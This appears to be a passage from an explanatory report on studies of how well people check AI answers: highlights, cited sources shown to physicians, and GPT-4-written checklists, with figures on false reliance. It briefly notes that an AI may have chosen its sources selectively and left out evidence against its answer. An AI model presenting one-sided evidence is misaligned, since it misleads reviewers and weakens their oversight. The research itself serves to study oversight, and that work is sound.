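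In *HoT* (2025), highlighting the facts a model had used cut the time people needed to check an answer by nearly 25%, to 47 seconds. With the highlights, people accepted 84% of the right answers and 45% of the wrong ones. The highlights made facts in the question easier to find but did not add any evidence.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) ran a more demanding test, in which 46 physicians, most of them experienced dermatologists, each answered 16 questions about skin conditions. The physicians then saw an AI's answer with its sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong. The table shows what they did when either they or the AI had been right, but not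 both.

| | At least one source seemed to support the AI | No source did |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, physician wrong: physician adopted the AI's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| AI wrong, physician right: physician kept own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

The physicians had good reason to care about the sources. On the 192 questions that three physicians each rated, most raters found a supporting source for about 143 of the AI's 168 right answers and 11 of its 24 wrong ones. That gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.9, compared with 1.03 for coherence in the earlier example of a model's reports. But nearly half of the wrong answers also seemed to have support, and in those cases most physicians gave up a right answer. When no source seemed to support the AI, they rejected two-thirds of the right answers that could have corrected their own.

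The experiment did not vary the sources at random. A physician who already found the AI's answer plausible may have been more willing to see support for it, so the sources may not have caused all of the difference. The AI also chose which sources to show and may have left out better evidence against its answer.

Reviewers can look for that evidence themselves. Recchia and colleagues tested how well this works in a second experiment, in which 106 freelancers judged GPT-4's answers to 48 questions in the same specialist fields. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, and the participants knew it was sometimes wrong. For each question, they read its answer and then researched it online for about 20 minutes without AI. Half also received a list of points to check, which GPT-4 had written. For a translation into Lojban, for example, the list suggested looking up the exact meaning of each disputed word.

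The lists did not help. People who had them were right 73% of the time and those without them 74%, and the two groups did about equally well on the questions GPT-4 had got wrong. Experts thought that only about 40% of the suggested points were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction. Researching a question also made people in both groups more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people became surer of the whole answer whenever they found support for any part of it.

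A separate group of ten people researched the same questions without seeing GPT-4's answers. They averaged 73%. The best two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, and the worst two scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to show that reviewers should do their research before reading a report. But those who read GPT-4's answers first spent about 16 hours on research and were right no more often than if they had accepted every answer unchecked.
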